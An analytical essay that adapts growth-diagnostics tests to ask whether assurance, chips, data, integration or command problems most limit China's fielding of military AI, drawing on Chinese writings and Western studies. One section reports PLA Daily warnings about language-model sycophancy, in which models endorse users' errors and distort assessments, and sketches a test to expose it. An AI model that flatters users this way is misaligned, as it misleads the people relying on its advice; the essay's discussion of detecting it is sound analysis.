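The search for a binding constraint comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) started from the disappointing results of standard economic reforms in many developing countries. They argued that governments should begin with the obstacle whose removal would have the largest direct effect on growth, rather than work through a long list of reforms. That obstacle may not be the one that looks worst. For example, a country with a very high tax on foreign borrowing could gain almost nothing from abolishing it if its companies have nothing worth investing in.

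*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) made the approach more systematic. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out four tests based on that work and applies them to the skills of a country's workforce. The same tests can be adapted to military AI.

The first test is whether the factor's implicit price is high. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little in the 1990s, so a shortage of savings could have explained slow growth in either country. But Brazil was paying real overnight interest rates of over 30 percent in 1998, while El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries in 2001. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco concluded that scarce savings held back Brazil, and that El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in.

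If assurance is the binding constraint on a military's AI, its programs should be competing for test engineers and time on test ranges, and giving up some performance for systems that are easier to certify. This scarcity can be hard to measure. Santos and Hani warn that subsidies and power cuts can make the official price of electricity meaningless as a sign of scarcity. Similarly, if an army assigns engineers by order, the length of the queue for a test range may be a better measure of scarcity than an engineer's salary.

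Another test is whether easing a suspected constraint leads to improvement. Money sent home by Salvadorans abroad rose dramatically, but domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment hardly changed, which is further evidence that a shortage of savings wasn't the problem. Similarly, Santos and Hani note that Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970 while its income per person stagnated, whereas Thailand's income boomed with a smaller expansion. For military AI, the test is whether fielding speeds up after a state opens a test centre or adopts a certification standard, and whether it also speeds up after the state gets better models.

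This test can miss a constraint when two factors are tied. Suppose assurance and data both permit 45 missions. Raising either one alone adds no missions, so each looks unimportant, but raising both by 10 adds 10 missions.

If a lack of assurance is holding a military back, it should also be looking for workarounds. It might keep a person in charge of every strike, use its AI only in empty waters, or buy foreign systems that have already passed their trials. But commanders may also keep people in charge for legal or political reasons, so a workaround is better evidence that assurance is the constraint when the officers who adopted it explain why.

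The last test is whether those who need the scarce factor least do best. The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's illustration that, of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, because water is scarce there. If assurance is scarce, AI should spread fastest in jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as translating documents or scheduling repairs, and slowest in weapons that choose their own targets. If chips are scarce, small programs should do well and large language models badly, however much or little harm their mistakes do.

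Comparing translation with weapons can mislead, because the two jobs differ in the data and communications they need, as well as in how serious a mistake would be. It would be better to compare two uses of nearly the same software, such as recognising vehicles in archived satellite photographs and recognising them for a missile in flight. Even these uses differ in another way, since the missile needs a small, fast computer on board.

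Critics often complain that growth diagnostics seldom produces priorities. Mercer-Blackman objects in *Constraints to growth* (*The Himalayan Times*) that almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. The same could easily happen with military AI, where every specialist can be right that their own problem is serious. Santos and Hani answer that a factor is binding only relative to the others, so an analyst has to examine the others before reaching a verdict. For a state such as China, that means looking for long queues, workarounds and uneven progress in data, chips, communications and command as well as in testing.

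## What do Chinese military writers say is holding back their AI?

Chinese officers and defence engineers often write about the weaknesses of China's military AI, and American researchers have read hundreds of their articles. The articles clearly show that reliability worries Chinese experts, but they are much weaker evidence that it is the binding constraint, partly because of who writes them and partly because of how the researchers chose them.

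### Seven barriers in 59 articles

The most detailed survey is Bresnick (2024), *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which covers articles from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database of academic papers for work on AI and weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and found about 250 papers, according to a Lawfare interview (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja (2024), *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick*). Bresnick read in full the 130 that dealt with military AI. Of those, 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding it.

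Authors from the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 list no author affiliation. Over three quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

Bresnick sorted the barriers into seven groups. The table's last column adds a judgement, not taken from the study, about how far assurance knowledge would help with each group.

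| Barrier | Example of a complaint | Would assurance knowledge ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Nobody can explain a neural network's outputs, and doctored inputs can fool it | Partly, because engineers still have to fix the faults that testers find |
| Data | China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some military records exist only on paper | Very little |
| Network security | Commanders can't know whether an enemy is already inside their networks | Partly |
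| Sensors | Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones in quality | No |
| Communications | Data links lack bandwidth, and jamming cuts drones off from their operators | No |
| Standards | Developers are building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust standards | Yes |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests are expensive and can't cover every scenario | Yes, although no military can test everything |

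The study lists 20 concerns under trustworthy AI, eight of them about explainability. Some Chinese writers call poor explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI development. Others warn that it would make AI dangerous in nuclear command or early-warning systems. On reliability, they write that AI still has serious limitations that could make it harder for the military to use, that autonomous weapons have reliability problems, and that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely. They also expect soldiers to use untrustworthy systems badly or not at all, which is how unreliability would delay fielding.

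The writers' complaints about testing are more practical. They say future wars will be too complex and uncertain for anyone to test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. Tests are also expensive and may be dangerous, and there are no agreed standards for them. They add that evaluators struggle to measure how intelligent a system is, and that people don't trust a system whose intelligence they can't verify.

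Some of these problems can't explain why China is behind, because the United States has them too. American testers can't try every scenario either, and neural networks are just as opaque to them. A shared problem causes a lag only if one side handles it worse, so the complaints about standards and testing matter more here than those about explainability. In the interview, Bresnick's impression was that China was still in the "beginning stages" of working out how to test military AI, while the US military spent a lot of time on the question.

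The study describes weak standards and testing as among the most serious threats to China's plans for linking its sensors, weapons and command systems, but it doesn't rank the seven barriers. The articles contain more detail on how China could build a testing system than on what is wrong with the present one. The study also excludes workforce problems and operational concepts by design, although the articles raise both, so it can't show that a shortage of good tests matters more than a shortage of skilled officers.

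### Following the footnotes

The three complaints about reliability come from five articles, one on military communications networks and the other four on international law, arms control, global strategic stability and the American militarisation of AI. One article on the US military's efforts to adopt AI is a source for five of the 20 concerns about trustworthiness. The points about untestable scenarios and dangerous tests both come from one article on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons.

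Authors who learned of these problems from American experience may still be right about them. The US Air Force program that failed when the camera angle changed would presumably have failed if China had built it. But an article about the Pentagon's difficulties or a possible treaty doesn't show which Chinese program is stuck or why. Bresnick avoids connecting the complaints to known Chinese systems, so the study doesn't identify any that stayed in the laboratory because nobody could show they were safe to field.

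The search terms probably also matter. Six of the seven English keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and the seventh combined AI with weapons. These terms will tend to find authors who worry about accidents and escalation. They will miss many who write about supply depots or aircraft maintenance and may have different complaints.

### Data, users and connections

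A more recent review for the research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), instead emphasises integration. This is the main theme of the more than 100 articles it drew on, which appeared in PLA-related journals and newspapers from January 2024 to July 2025. PLA authors want AI to connect every step of the "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it. They also want it to combine information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and to coordinate groups of drones.

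This goal makes the binding constraint harder to identify. A program that recognises ships perfectly is of little use if it can't pass their positions to a missile battery, and better testing of the program won't fix the data link. But connecting systems also creates new things to test. A swarm can malfunction even when every drone in it has passed its own tests. Some of the writers in Bresnick's study want developers to test each component rigorously before linking it to the others.

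Wang and colleagues group the PLA's self-described weaknesses under three headings: scarce data and inadequate algorithms, commanders who don't understand AI well enough, and vulnerabilities that AI creates. Underwater sensors are limited and few datasets exist for them, and there may be too little real data on complex air combat. PLA researchers suggest collecting more data, standardising measurements, writing algorithms that learn from small samples, and filling gaps with synthetic data.

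Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers in China have warned of "model collapse" in defence systems, which happens when developers retrain models on the models' own outputs over several generations. The outputs become more uniform and more biased. A military that uses such synthetic data to make up for a shortage of real data might therefore make its systems less reliable. Better testing would reveal the damage but would not supply the missing data.

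The complaints about commanders partly concern responsibility. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because AI models can't take responsibility for actions, their users must ask suitable questions, understand the models' limits and establish who is accountable. Other authors propose standard AI courses and a library of worked examples. These proposals resemble the operator training that forms part of assurance knowledge, but an officer can know a great deal about AI and still have no evidence about a particular system.

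An older CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 found a different set of major obstacles: limited data, staff who lacked technical skills or security clearances, and too few advanced chips. Data is a prominent obstacle in all three reviews, and staff skills are prominent in the two that didn't exclude them. Standards and testing are a main heading only in Bresnick's.

The three teams read different journals and asked different questions, which can change the findings drastically. Their results therefore don't show that China solved its testing problem after 2022. Most of the scholars that Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, yet Wang and colleagues found relatively little PLA research on escalation. The difference could be a real change of interest, but Bresnick searched for "strategic stability" by name, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily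 on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. The choice of journals could also make concerns about testing almost disappear from the findings.

Reliability does appear in the newer articles. Three researchers led by Tang Xueqin, from the PLA's logistics engineering university, write that AI can't yet optimise deliveries on the battlefield because of problems with energy supply, the movement of humanoid robots and the reliability of AI algorithms. This is an unusually direct statement that unreliable AI is holding back a particular use. But the researchers also name two other obstacles, and better testing would not solve the problem of energy supply.

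Wang and colleagues also found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage logistics information, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of drones. Either scarce assurance or secrecy would produce this pattern. If assurance is scarce, AI should progress faster in logistics, because miscounting a crate is much less serious than firing a missile at the wrong ship. But Chinese media also rarely cover AI in weapons in as much depth as AI in logistics, so the absence of published results for weapons is only weak evidence that none exist.

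### Models that invent and models that agree

Chinese writers also describe new reliability problems that came with language models. The most familiar is hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood. *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future's report on China's military intelligence, cites a June 2024 article by researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities. They found that current language models had serious hallucination problems and were unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. The same article described how they had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to do this work better, so their criticism of ordinary models also supported the case for their own.

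An earlier article from the academy, published in November 2023, recommended that defence intelligence staff introduce generative AI gradually, evaluate its performance, combine it with human work, and develop ways to trace and verify its output. The article treats reliability as a problem to manage during fielding rather than one that must be solved first.

In June 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, published a paper with a similar warning. The South China Morning Post reported on it in August, and the aviation blog MiGFlug summarises it in *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026). Zhang wrote that language models can invent a foreign aircraft's length, payload or combat radius, and can get its radar's frequency bands wrong. A design team that relied on such an answer could shape a stealth aircraft to evade the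 wrong radar frequencies. Zhang still considered the models good at searching large amounts of data and analysing weapons' performance.

Stories of this kind warrant some caution. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* complains that the newspaper often bases a science story entirely on one paper in a Chinese journal. The newspaper once reported that PLA researchers had tested a military AI on commercial chatbots from Baidu and iFlyTek. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the military AI did not exist and that the "experiments" were merely prompts and answers. The Chengdu story is less prone to this error because it concerns an engineer's opinion, not a secret capability, but one engineer's opinion doesn't show that the institute has limited its use of AI.

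Models that tell users what they want to hear cause a subtler problem. On June 9, 2026, the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the commission that runs China's armed forces, called this "sycophancy" a "severe threat" to military operations. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper warned that models may endorse obvious errors, distort assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the user has already made. The newspaper attributed the tendency to how developers train models, including their use of human feedback.

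Sycophancy raises operators' trust in a model while making it less reliable. A general who favours a landing on the northern beach will probably trust a model more if it agrees, even as its advice gets worse. Asking officers whether they are satisfied with the model would therefore hide the fault. Testers could expose it by asking the same question many times, changing only which beach the officer claims to prefer, and checking whether the model's advice changes. Assurance knowledge would be useful here, because both users and ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss the problem.

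The same article, however, described generative AI as already spreading rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Its author was worried about the side effects of adopting AI, which do not necessarily delay adoption. Another PLA Daily article, on the war in Iran, described AI as a "core engine" reshaping warfare and its rapid transformation for combat as "inevitable", according to the South China Morning Post.

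### "The commander decides"

The PLA Daily also insists that human commanders must make the final decisions. If it does so because AI is unreliable, better assurance might persuade the PLA to delegate more. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) measured how often the newspaper makes this point. Lim used keywords to select roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. Of these, 45 articles from 2018 stated that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI in operations, compared with 153 from 2025.

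Most of the increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI. Articles that mentioned AI or related subjects rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share asserting the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025 instead of 153, so only about 36 reflect a greater emphasis. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, and relative to those the emphasis has hardly changed. The newspaper has held this position fairly steadily since at least 2018, before modern chatbots existed, so their particular failings are unlikely to be the cause.

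Lim produced these counts with a computer search of the full text for combinations of Chinese terms and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand. This method can process far more text than a person could read, but it records how often certain wording appears, not what each author meant. The search might count an article describing American rules on human control alongside one setting out the PLA's own. Lim therefore treats the numbers as a measure of how the newspaper frames the issue, rather than a close reading of each article.

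The PLA Daily's main argument for keeping a human commander in charge is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Even a perfectly reliable machine could not meet this requirement, because nobody can hold it responsible, so more test evidence would not help. According to The Week (2025), the newspaper has also presented human decisions as protection against errors that arise because AI is a "black box", which is a problem that assurance could address. The PLA's own explanation is mostly about accountability, although keeping a commander in charge also looks like a workaround that a military short of assurance would adopt.

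The principle of human control is also useful in diplomacy. On March 11, 2026, a journalist asked China's defence ministry about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised unrestricted military use of AI and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Officials who use the principle to criticise a rival have a reason to affirm it publicly, whether or not Chinese commanders follow it in private.

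### How frank are experts with one another?

Bresnick gives good reasons to doubt that the journal articles are an attempt to mislead foreigners. They are written in Chinese for other Chinese defence experts, and the writers would be unlikely to misdescribe technology to their own colleagues on purpose. In the Lawfare interview, Bresnick added that many of the articles are hard to find online, and that censors may control such journals less tightly than the mass media. The argument is much weaker for the PLA Daily, where everything printed needs institutional approval and the editors know that foreigners read it.

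But a sincere author can still exaggerate, because the domestic audience includes people who control budgets. The complaint that Chinese sensors lag behind foreign ones comes from a vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who also calls for an industrial policy to fund companies that make materials for advanced sensors. The older CSET study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI and often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to invest more. Test engineers presumably want funding too, for test ranges.

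Bresnick's method makes it harder to tell whether an author is admitting a weakness or only asking for something new. Open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop something as evidence that China lacks it. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it means that a call for new testing standards counts as evidence of a weakness even when the author is promoting their own speciality or repeating what the Pentagon has recommended for itself.

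Many of the writers also have little contact with the programs that matter. Academics outside the PLA have limited access to sensitive technology, and even PLA authors may not know of the latest advances or have permission to discuss them. If a secret unit had developed excellent methods for testing drones, the published complaints about testing might be the same. The complaints may also be out of date. Chen's *Breaking the black box* reports that researchers in Xian are building an air combat system that can explain its decisions. If it works outside the laboratory, it would address one of the most common complaints of 2020 to 2022.

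Censorship is a more serious difficulty because it limits discussion of some obstacles more than others. An engineer can publish an article about poor sensors but can hardly publish one that blames the country's leaders. Lim found a clear example in the PLA Daily's coverage of data. The number of articles linking AI to data quality or management rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some are technically sophisticated, warning that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets and that narrow training sets can produce systems with "high score, low ability", a phrase that also fits the US Air Force program.

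The newspaper also writes about false reporting and fabricated data. Lim searched in several ways for an article linking these problems to military AI but found none. One possible link is that officers under political pressure, for instance during the recent purges, might file false reports that corrupt the data military AI uses. Perhaps nobody at the newspaper has noticed the connection, or perhaps nobody is allowed to print it, and open sources can't settle which. Either way, a count of published complaints will overrepresent problems that engineers can safely describe, such as weak testing, compared with those that have a political cause.

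## What do China's purchases, deployments and command problems reveal about the bottleneck?

The PLA's purchases are better evidence of its priorities than its journals, where engineers can call for better tests without the PLA having to pay for them. But an order doesn't show that the product arrived or worked.

### Small orders and short deadlines

The PLA advertises many of its needs in requests for proposals, which describe a product and invite companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger collection, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips to later papers.

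Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were for trials or prototypes, and that the PLA may expect little of any single project. The PLA is probably not short of prototypes if it is ordering experiments this quickly.

Assurance matters most when somebody chooses which prototypes go to operational units, but the requests only cover earlier steps. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell which projects produced a working system or which systems the PLA adopted. The requests would look the same whether hundreds of prototypes were in use or nearly all were in storage. The lack of requests for major weapons doesn't show that the PLA distrusts AI in weapons either, because the documents were unclassified and aimed especially at companies that hadn't worked with the PLA before.

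Some requests set something close to an acceptance threshold. Buyers wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below 1 in 10 million that could also identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. By the formula for clean trials, showing an error rate that low takes about 30 million trials without an error. A camera company might manage that with stored photographs, but a torpedo designer couldn't run that many trials. Another request, for software that detects deepfakes, asked for three benchmark datasets along with four detection models. So at least some PLA buyers know how to ask for evidence. But Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by type, so we can't tell from their study how much of the PLA's effort goes into testing.

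### Software for officers whom leaders don't trust

The PLA also asked for many kinds of decision-support software. Some would predict unrest and political tension from news and social media. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues suggest that such software particularly attracts the PLA because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement, but the requests themselves don't establish that motive. Lim found almost no support in the PLA Daily for using AI as a substitute for weak commanders, though the PLA would be unlikely to announce such a plan in its official newspaper.

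If the interpretation is right, the acceptance threshold for this software may be quite low, because it only has to choose better plans than the officer does. Suppose an officer picks the best plan 60 percent of the time and the software picks it 70 percent of the time. The software would still be unreliable, but a leader who cared only about results would field it. Testers would need about 140 scored decisions for a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the software does better than 60 percent. Scoring those decisions is the hard part, because nobody really knows after a peacetime exercise which plan would have won.

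### What the PLA already uses

The best public evidence of use concerns language models. In June 2025, Recorded Future judged that the PLA had very likely moved quickly to adopt DeepSeek's models early that year, and was likely using them for intelligence work. The judgement about intelligence work rests on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model, and contractors have an incentive to exaggerate. PLA patent applications describe systems that draft intelligence products and process satellite images, but an application shows only that somebody designed the system.

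The known uses were broader by November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees found that the PLA uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises. They also cited procurement records for servers that could run such models in a command system. Other PLA projects involved medical records, support for doctors' decisions, and software development on isolated internal networks. None of these uses is a weapon that chooses its own targets. The committees' chairmen have a reason to stress military links because they want tighter restrictions on Chinese models in the United States. Procurement records also don't prove routine use.

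One way to identify the bottleneck is to check whether fielding speeds up after a suspected constraint eases. In June 2024, PLA researchers still considered ordinary language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. By early 2025, the PLA was very likely adopting DeepSeek's models quickly. The obvious change in between was that Chinese developers had begun to release much better models that anyone could download. No comparable advance in Chinese military testing is publicly known.

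For language models, then, the main constraint was probably the supply of good ones that the PLA could run itself. Besides performing well, the new models eased a security problem, because a unit can run a downloaded model on a closed network without sending its secrets to a company.

### The hunt for Nvidia chips

Another test for a bottleneck is whether the resource has a high implicit price, and the PLA has gone to great trouble to get foreign chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traces a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and middlemen. It finds that the PLA kept acquiring advanced Nvidia chips years after the United States restricted them.

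The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), the commission cited records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked bodies sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that the commission called China's gap in computing power "substantial" and blamed it largely on US export controls. June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, included an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

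Chips are scarce in China, but this doesn't show that they limit the fielding of military AI. Much of the known demand for them comes from research and simulation. Large language models need far more computing power than most other military software, so they should have spread slowly through the PLA if chips were the main obstacle to fielding. They seem to have spread quickly.

One possible reason, from Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), is that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to use. Luong was writing about Chinese industry, but a PLA unit that downloads a trained model also avoids the expense of training one. Chips may therefore limit the PLA's ability to train new models and run huge simulations more than its ability to use existing software.

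Two changes in November 2026 should help settle whether chips are the main bottleneck. The US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips remotely in places such as Malaysia, and Nvidia stopped shipping the Hopper chips it was licensed to sell in China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter. If the PLA's use of AI keeps spreading at the same pace once existing stocks are in use, chips were probably not the main obstacle.

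If chips turn out to be the constraint, assurance knowledge would be worth little to the PLA, though it could still save some chips. If testers showed that a model running on one server did a job as dependably as one that needed eight, the PLA could equip eight units instead of one. But testing that relies on billions of simulated runs would also use chips.

### No war to learn from

China hasn't fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, and its air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. Both details come from *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of the PLA's weaknesses by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), as summarised by Ma (2026) in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. The PLA's exercises are a poor substitute for combat experience, because many are scripted, predictable or too easy. Some Chinese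 studies dismiss heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style".

An AI model trained on scripted exercises learns to expect an enemy who follows the script, and a test based on the same exercises overstates how well the model would predict a real one. Testers need realistic cases as much as developers do, so a shortage of combat data also makes it harder to show that a system is reliable. Improving only the testing methods, or only the training data, might achieve very little.

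The PLA is trying several ways around the problem. FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia think tank, describes the PLA's use of AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. The PLA also studies other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, equipment and changes to its units.

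Some PLA training now includes deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart, according to Defense One (2025). Recordings from such drills would be good material for testing recognition software because they include deliberate attempts to deceive.

If data is the constraint, assurance knowledge has moderate value. A good tester can tell a regiment which decoys to build and which weather to fly in, so that a limited number of flights produces more useful recordings. Recordings from a real war would help much more. The United States has some from operations against weaker opponents such as Iran, but Jones and colleagues point out that it too lacks recent experience fighting a major power. American test methods would not give China realistic data on a war with the United States.

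### Targets that move

Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle in a major war with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets it didn't plan for. Observers told them that the PLA's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones.

Recognition software is only one part of this task. Suppose a program finds an enemy ship in ten seconds, but the report takes half an hour to pass from a satellite unit through a joint headquarters to a missile brigade. A ship travelling at 30 knots would move 15 nautical miles (about 28 kilometres) in that time. Proof that the program is 99 percent accurate would not help the brigade find the ship again.

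The PLA's requests are consistent with an integration problem. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for systems to combine data from ships, aircraft, satellites and drones. Others were for networks that could link soldiers with vehicles, or move data between ships and aircraft. These are hard engineering problems for any military, but part of the difficulty is organisational. Jones and colleagues think the standing joint commands the PLA has created over the past decade will help its services fight together, but that deeper changes in its institutions and culture will take continuous effort.

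Assurance knowledge would help somewhat here too. Testers could time the whole chain from satellite to missile and find where it breaks, or check that every service's software interprets the same message the same way. But they can't make a navy officer share a sensor with the army. Only senior commanders can do that, and the PLA has recently lost many of them.

### Commissars and empty posts

PLA units have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar who represents the Communist Party. China's leaders regard this arrangement as a strength because it reinforces party control. Jones and colleagues warn that the commander and commissar may disagree in combat and that the arrangement may slow the unit's response. Better test evidence would not resolve such disagreements unless they were about whether the software works.

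The purges have made the problem worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the officer responsible for operational planning. That left the commission with two members, Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have a permanent holder.

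An acting commander who has watched superiors disappear has little reason to approve a risky new system. CSIS's researchers describe a culture in which one mistake can end a career. Assurance knowledge might be more valuable in such a culture, because an officer whose system failed could point to a recognised certificate instead of having to defend their own judgement. But a certificate would not protect an officer whose real offence was loyalty to the wrong patron.

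The purges may also speed adoption. Lim argues that leaders who distrust their commanders both purge them and turn to AI, hoping machines can compensate. It is also unclear how much damage the purges have done. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, notes that the Pentagon's December 2025 report found the PLA still advancing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, reviews a debate among specialists over whether the PLA's political role stops it from fighting well.

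### Results that nobody can believe

Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and falsified evaluation reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA and the defence industry. They may overstate the problem, because they set out to examine weaknesses and many of their interviews were with operators from countries that face the PLA. But China's own leaders confirm that the problem exists. According to Lim, disciplinary rules the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Neither source documents a faked test of an AI system, but there is no obvious reason AI would be exempt.

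Better methods don't help much if somebody changes the results afterwards. Suppose half of the AI patrol boat prototypes never fail and the other half fail in one encounter in 50, which is far too often. The navy approves any boat that gets through a series of trials without a failure. The table shows what share of the approved boats would be bad, first with honest reporting and then if somebody reports one failed series in five as a pass.

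| Clean trials required | Bad boats among those approved, honest reporting | Bad boats among those approved, one failed series in five reported as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 33% |
| 299 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 2,995 | Almost none | 17% |

A longer test nearly eliminates the bad boats if results are reported honestly, but if passes are faked, about one approved boat in six is still bad, however many trials the navy requires. To reduce that share, the navy would need testers who don't answer to the builder, recordings that nobody can edit, and surprise retests. A rival could share some of the assurance knowledge this requires, but it can't supply leaders willing to let an inspector embarrass a favoured program.

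Faked test results by themselves speed up fielding, because a boat that falsely passes goes to sea sooner than one that fails. They can explain a lag only indirectly, by undermining trust. If commanders know that some certificates are false but can't tell which, they may distrust all of them. From outside, this would look like a shortage of assurance, even though the state had plenty of test reports and good methods.

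### What each explanation predicts

| If this is the constraint | Outsiders should see | What they do see |
|---|---|---|
| Missing assurance | Shelved prototypes, purchases of test equipment, AI confined to advice | Many prototypes with unknown fates, a few requests for test data, official insistence on human decisions |
| Chips | A hunt for foreign chips, slow spread of large models | A hunt for foreign chips, rapid spread of large models |
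| Combat data | Simulated wars and close study of real ones | Both |
| Integration | Demand for networks and data fusion, tools that work alone but not together | The demand, but no public evidence about how the tools work together |
| Weak or fearful commanders | Software that compensates for officers, stalled approvals | Demand for the software, but no public evidence about approvals |
| False reporting | Systems that pass tests and then fail in use | Rules against fabricated results, but no public case involving AI |

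The shelved prototypes would be the best evidence that assurance is missing, but they are very hard for outsiders to see. Chip purchases can be traced through suppliers and shell companies, while a queue for a military test range leaves almost no public record, so the lack of any reported queue is weak evidence that testing is plentiful. Comparing implicit prices will therefore tend to identify chips as the bottleneck, whether or not they are.

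Confining AI to advice doesn't show that assurance is the PLA's main bottleneck. This workaround would suit a military that lacks assurance, but the PLA has workarounds for nearly everything it lacks, including middlemen for chips and wargames for combat experience.

The last diagnostic test is whether the users who need a scarce factor least are doing best. The PLA's known uses of language models are mostly in jobs where a mistake does limited harm or a person can catch it, such as cyber training and medical paperwork. As with the PLA's progress in logistics, scarce assurance or secrecy about weapons could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that language models are good at language. The requests show that the PLA isn't avoiding dangerous uses altogether, because Probasco and colleagues found experiments with AI targeting in every domain, from submarines to satellites. Most of those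 requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, which leaves room for a person to decide whether to attack.

A lack of assurance remains a plausible constraint on Chinese AI weapons, but it is unlikely to explain any lag in language models. A single verdict on "military AI" would hide this difference.

### Intelligence analysis, decision support and drones

In intelligence analysis, the PLA seems able to field AI without much assurance that it is reliable, because an analyst reads the output before anyone acts on it. In 2023, its researchers complained that they had too little specialised text for training models and that state secrets were difficult to use as training data. Security restrictions and a lack of data therefore seem to limit this use of AI more than testing does.

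Assurance knowledge would mainly make the existing tools more useful. Suppose a report used to take an analyst eight hours to write. A model can now draft it in minutes, but checking the draft takes six hours, so the analyst saves about two. If tests showed that nearly all the errors were in dates and equipment specifications, the analyst could check only those, perhaps in two hours, and save about six.

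For decision support, the quality of the PLA's own records may matter most. Lim points out that these tools often depend on what people report, such as unit readiness and the state of supplies. If a brigade claims 40 working launchers and has 25, the software will plan for 40. Testers would find the error if they counted the launchers, but not if they checked the plan against the same records.

Better testing could also identify software that skews its answers toward what the user wants to hear, but the leading state has little knowledge to share about how to verify that the most ambitious command assistants are reliable. And if leaders want the software because they distrust their officers, they may field it before they have good evidence that it works.

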